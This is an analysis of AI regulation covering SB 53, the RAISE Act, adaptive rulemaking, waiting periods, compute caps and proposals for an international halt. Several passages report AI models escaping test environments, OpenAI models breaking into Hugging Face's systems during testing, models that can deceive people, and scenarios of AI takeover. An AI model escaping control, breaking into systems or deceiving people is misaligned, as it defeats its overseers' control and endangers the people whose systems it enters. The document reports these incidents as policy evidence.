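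California's procedure is weaker because the state's Department of Technology, which will review the definitions every year from 2027, can only recommend changes. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly. The annual review in the final law shortens the recognition stage, but the legislature still has to go through the whole decision stage.

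Changing the threshold would also fix only part of the problem. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a way to replace the measure as well as its value. Regulators could keep training compute as a cheap first filter, then test the models above the threshold with as much computing power as a determined user could afford. They would still need a power like the Commission's to designate models below it.

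### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require companies to produce information. Neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The law also protects whistleblowers. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

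New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act does not protect whistleblowers. Neither state requires independent audits, but a similar 2026 law in Illinois does.

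These laws turn some voluntary promises into duties, but each company writes its own plan. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic keeps its legal compliance plan separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore promise more in the voluntary document than in the one the state enforces.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) presents California's SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, because the information it collects now can support better rules later. The paper also argues that the state needs stronger testing and better information about serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that compulsory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

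California is already considering the next step. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. It doesn't give the number that the state learned about through SB 53, so it is weak evidence that the reporting system worked.

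The recommendations are not law. California bills usually take effect the following January, and a faster start generally needs a two-thirds vote or emergency powers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. At METR's November rate, the longest tasks AI can complete would grow about 13-fold by then.

The federal government may also intervene. The Trump administration has opposed state laws on advanced AI and set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A bill in Congress would instead set a national minimum, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

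### Does adaptive regulation work in practice?

There is little evidence on this question, partly because few governments have fully tried writing such rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found few US health, safety and environmental programmes that had both committed in advance to re-examining a rule and organised research to inform the new decision. Aviation safety was one of the better examples. One agency investigates crashes and recommends changes, and a different one writes the rules, so the investigators don't have to defend rules of their own.

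Another example is the US limit on fine particles in the air, which damage the heart and lungs. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the first limit in 1997, critics objected that it relied heavily on two studies. The government promised another review before enforcing the limit, and Congress paid for a large research programme. An independent reanalysis in 2000 largely confirmed the two studies. The EPA later reduced the yearly limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

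The science and the rule both improved, but slowly. The Clean Air Act requires a review every five years, but EPA completed reviews of its particle limits in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. Every interval was longer than five years, and two were about twice that. The 1997 review came only after the American Lung Association sued. Such a schedule can work for air pollution, whose chemistry stays the same, but it would be far too slow for a threshold that developers can make obsolete in a year.

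Most of the evidence on supervised trials is about whether they help companies. A 2020 study by Cornelli and colleagues found that firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards. This finding suggests that investors value the regulator's attention, but it doesn't show that the regulator wrote better rules.

For AI in Europe, the closest thing to evidence is expert opinion. *Governing rapid technological change* surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and other specialists in mid-2024. Of those who answered, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. In a second round, respondents were asked what would help the AI Act stay current.

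| Measure | Share calling it somewhat or very important |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 84% |
| Updates through delegated and implementing acts | 78% |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 61% |
| A risk-based approach | 61% |
| Standards developed with industry | 55% |
| National sandboxes and test sites | 50% |

Only 18 people answered this question, and industry was barely represented in the survey, so the small differences mean little. But the experts' emphasis on resources has held up well. Regulators can do little with a power to revise rules if they lack the staff to use it, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties two years later mainly because standards were missing and authorities were unprepared.

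### Objections and replies

**Rules that keep changing make it hard for companies to plan.** A developer might spend a year building a compliance system for a threshold that the regulator then replaces. Reuel and Undheim accept that adaptive governance can create this uncertainty. Companies can tolerate it more easily if the law states which parts may change, when, and with how much notice. Fixed rules can be unpredictable too. The EU's high-risk duties had set dates, but lawmakers postponed them at the last moment. Companies might have been able to plan better around a published schedule of reviews.

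**Industry will capture the reviews.** Each revision gives companies another chance to lobby, and they have the money to take part every time. The state laws show that this concern is realistic. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after technology companies lobbied. CSIS adds that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it, and that New York removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that OpenAI now endorses the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

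However, all of that lobbying took place during ordinary lawmaking, and a law that is hard to revise would keep those concessions for longer. One protection is to let an agency tighten a rule on its own but require a legislative vote to relax it. This would make capture harder, but it would also make mistaken rules harder to remove, so it suits catastrophic risks better than cases like the saccharin label.

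EPA's record shows that even a legal deadline may not ensure that reviews happen, and US agencies often left their interim rules unfinished. The remedy is to attach a consequence to a missed review. An expiry date does this, but it lets opponents of a safeguard end it by blocking the renewal. For a dangerous technology, the law could instead keep the rule in force and let citizens sue to force the review, as the American Lung Association did. It could also tighten the rule automatically if the review is late, which would give companies a reason to want the review finished.

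**The trigger will come too late.** This is the most serious problem for fast risks. Suppose that a company tests its models every three months and needs another six to build the safeguards. A model could cross the trigger just after a test, so the safeguards might arrive nine months later. If the relevant ability doubles every T months, the trigger has to be no higher than

2^(−9/T)

of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of seven months, that is 41% of the dangerous level. With METR's more recent figure of 3.6 months, it is only 18%. Dangerous abilities may not grow at the same rate as METR's time horizon, and a sudden jump would need a larger margin.

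An earlier trigger causes more false alarms, and companies and governments will resist expensive measures that often prove unnecessary. Rules can instead use several triggers. An early one might require more frequent testing and the preparation of safeguards, and a later one would put those safeguards into use. If the safeguards were ready and tests were monthly, the delay would fall from nine months to one. Even with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the later trigger could then be set at up to 82% of the dangerous level.

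## Can the technology be slowed so that understanding catches up?

Reporting duties, triggers and delegated powers shorten the policy lag. *Pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast a technology advances without stopping it, would lengthen the lead time instead. People who want to slow down advanced AI have made four kinds of proposal, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

| Proposal | What developers would have to stop | Example |
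|---|---|---|
| Build the ability to slow down later | nothing yet | research on checking what AI chips are doing |
| Wait between models | using the newest model to develop the next one, for a fixed time | 14 days, 60 to 90 days, or nine months |
| Cap development | spending more than a set share of computing power on it | 70% of computing power must serve customers |
| Halt | training more capable general-purpose models | a treaty that might last for decades |

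A halt goes beyond pacing, but its supporters propose it for the same reason.

### Building the ability to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories said that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the leading developers together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace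 AI* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories' claim that the tools are missing is debatable. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down, with little preparation, by placing auditors inside them. It accepts that a deal with China would need better technology, because neither country would trust the other's auditors. The signatories' claim is therefore more convincing for international pacing than for pacing within the United States.

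The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the statement in August and found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It also called the word "pacing" vague and suggested an if-then version. The government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have a reason to move staff and computing power to safety research or to useful applications of existing models.

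IFP recommends 23 preparations, including at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens in it. Most of these would be useful even if nobody slowed down, so they keep the option open at little extra cost. But they also take time to put in place, and a government that finishes them after the dangerous research has begun will have gained little.

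### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for slower progress now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the whole internet. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

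On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law with five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
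- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government could hold back models that reached certain levels of ability until safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

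Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

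### How much time would a wait gain?

A 90-day wait delays the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days delays its successor by

W × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Waiting 90 days to use each new model then delays research by 30 days each time, a 60-day wait delays it by 20 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by less than five. Over six generations, the delays add up to six months, four months and four weeks, respectively.

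Lifland (2026) gets similar results from a much more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout this period would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are central estimates from wide ranges, and the estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

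The formula also shows that a wait matters most when progress is fastest. If a new model barely helps with research, s is close to 1 and the company loses almost nothing, but if the model triples the pace, the company loses two-thirds of the waiting time. The AI Futures Project observes that people who doubt AI will greatly accelerate research therefore have little reason to oppose a wait.

Lifland calculates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues, so the training run can start from a better position in January. But Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks may be enough for that even if it hardly changes when powerful AI arrives.

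The table compares the waits with the work they are supposed to allow.

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days |
| Usual gap between publishing a US rule and its taking effect | 30 or 60 days |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| Median major US rule, by the Cato Institute's count | 401 days |
| Fastest of the six treaties dated earlier | 4.4 years |
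| EU high-risk duties, from proposal to first application | over 6.5 years |

Ninety days is enough for one careful outside assessment and 14 days for some quick tests, but neither is enough to make a law. In the earlier example, a rule takes three years to write and enforce, and a dangerous capability is two years away. Delaying the capability by five months would leave the rule seven months late instead of twelve. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello to another tree. A short delay can help an evaluator who is already inside the company or an agency that already has the power to act, but not a legislature that hasn't started writing a law.

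### Too little or too much?

Some critics think Amodei offers far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the call for federal law to leave states free to go further, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small.

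Others see self-interest. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

Sacks has a point about some parts of the plan. Testing and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income, and Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that preserves every company's current position would benefit the leaders. The waiting period is harder to explain as a benefit to them, because it falls on whoever has the strongest model and gives competitors time to catch up. Congress could reduce the risk of capture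 by applying the law only above a high level of capability and letting an agency choose the evaluators.

The US government has accepted some of the milder ideas. Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In early November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). A compulsory wait therefore seems unlikely soon.

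### Limiting computing power

A longer wait could slow development further. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its alternative is to require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

Safety research is often hard to tell from other research, so a company could disguise capability research as safety work. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised its capability research would then be funding discoveries that its competitors could use.

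*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard limit on computing power for research with a tax that rises below the limit. The limit is for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as loss of control, while the tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt.

The more AI progress depends on chips, the more a cap would slow it. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. METR's November doubling time would then rise from about 110 days to 220, and the horizon would grow about 3.5-fold over a 401-day rulemaking instead of 13-fold. But the model excludes the possibility that AI could keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. That possibility is one of the main reasons for wanting a cap, and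 METR's findings at Anthropic count somewhat against excluding it.

### The case for a long halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, think only a worldwide halt would be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

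Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was trained with about four times as many operations as the limit would allow. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

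The draft also bans some research, though it acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea. Without the ban, training would keep getting more efficient, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers.

They want every country to join because a partial halt would end too soon. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else might catch up within a couple of years. They also want the treaty to be able to last for decades. A five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk, but nobody knows how long it will take to learn to align a superintelligence, and governments would also need time to deal with unemployment and concentrated power. They would consider lifting the ban once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems.

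If alignment takes decades, a 90-day wait is far too short, and a halt is the only one of the four proposals that might last long enough. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages. Delay may also have made their draft treaty harder to carry out. They wrote in 2025 that once AI could do a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI may be near or past that point, so a treaty signed now might need much more intrusive inspections.

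### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would catch up. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns a lot by copying their models and methods. On either estimate, the United States could delay for a few months and keep its lead. It would probably lose that lead if it took the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for, unless China also slowed down or found progress harder. Lifland makes the same criticism, and wants to pause immediately and then make a serious attempt to negotiate with China. If that failed, he would resume development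 as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

A company that slows down may also keep more of its lead if it uses the time to protect its models from theft, because a year's lead is of little use if a foreign government can steal the models in a week.

Slowing down also postpones benefits. Nick Bostrom has developed this argument most fully. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient who needs dangerous heart surgery, since about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing. In the simplest version of his model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if a superintelligence succeeded. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases their life expectancy when

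(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This startling figure depends on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and someone who cares about them would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk. He stresses in an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out this perspective and other important factors. Some proposals would also keep some of the benefits. A cap, for example, could leave more computing power for doctors and scientists to use existing models.

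Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. If the military were exempt, more AI work might move there, where the public sees less of it. Enforcing a long ban might require a powerful system of control that a government could misuse.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such a system, but think that superintelligence itself would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This is a good reply if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, but a weaker one if the halt lasts for decades, because many successive governments would then control the inspections. A waiting period affects power differently. If a company can sell a model before using it for research, the public may get access to the strongest AI before the company's own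 researchers do.

Progress might also be faster when a restriction ends. Suppose a cap keeps training runs at the same size for three years while the world's supply of chips doubles each year. When the cap ends, companies could suddenly train with eight times as much computing power. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this kind of rapid catch-up requires that the restriction end suddenly and that progress be able to return to roughly where it would have been. Governments can prevent a sudden end by raising the cap gradually. In case an international deal collapses, the AI Futures Project proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's computing power, which would itself be dangerous.

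### What makes a month of delay worth having?

Bostrom's model also shows how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. When people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year increases life expectancy only if it lowers that chance by about 2 percentage points. If the chance is 5%, the year must lower it by about 2.3 points, almost half of the risk. Waiting is therefore easiest to justify when the danger is high and safety research is making progress.

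Nobody has measured how many percentage points of risk a month of safety research removes. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which careful regulation lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40% while the United States keeps its lead, which would allow about a year of delay. Even a tenth of that reduction would easily justify the year by Bostrom's standard. But the group chose these numbers for illustration, and much of the improvement would come from the regulation rather than the extra time.

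There is a little evidence that AI can make safety research more productive. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. But success on one problem with a measurable score is weak evidence that AI can help with problems nobody knows how to score. Scher and colleagues add that researchers would have to trust the models that did the work, and establishing whether models can be trusted is part of the purpose of alignment research.

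A delay is also more useful if researchers have models with the capabilities they need to study. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own, as they now can. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress in the weeks or months after the first fully capable system exists, followed by about a year of slower but still good progress. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause before using the system widely.

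A system capable of escaping its developers' control could do so during the pause, so Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier. The Hugging Face incident supports both sides, since it gave researchers a real failure to study but happened during testing, before OpenAI had released the model. It also suggests that researchers already have plenty to learn from existing models, so they could make use of a delay now, even if they would learn more from a later one.

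The AI Futures Project also expects time to be most valuable late in the process, but it sees reasons to start early, because officials would gain experience and a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it. In 1974 biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments to agree on safeguards. Anthropic's transfer of staff also gives its delay a purpose, though nobody outside the company can yet tell what the work has produced.

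Finally, a company or country that slows down needs to know that others have done the same. Inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. But the proposed hardware controls are still mostly prototypes or plans, and Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips.

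A waiting period is harder to check than a limit on chips. If an engineer asks the newest model to fix a program the company uses both to serve customers and to train models, an evaluator has to decide whether that counts as research. An American regulator might trust evaluators inside the company, but the Chinese government would have little reason to.

Anthropic had recognised this problem by June, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American reports that the company considered credible proof of slowing essential but gave few specifics. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown. Since then, Anthropic has gone beyond stating its intent by postponing a training run and letting in outside evaluators. But its 14-day wait is voluntary, and the company can end the experiment at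 any time.
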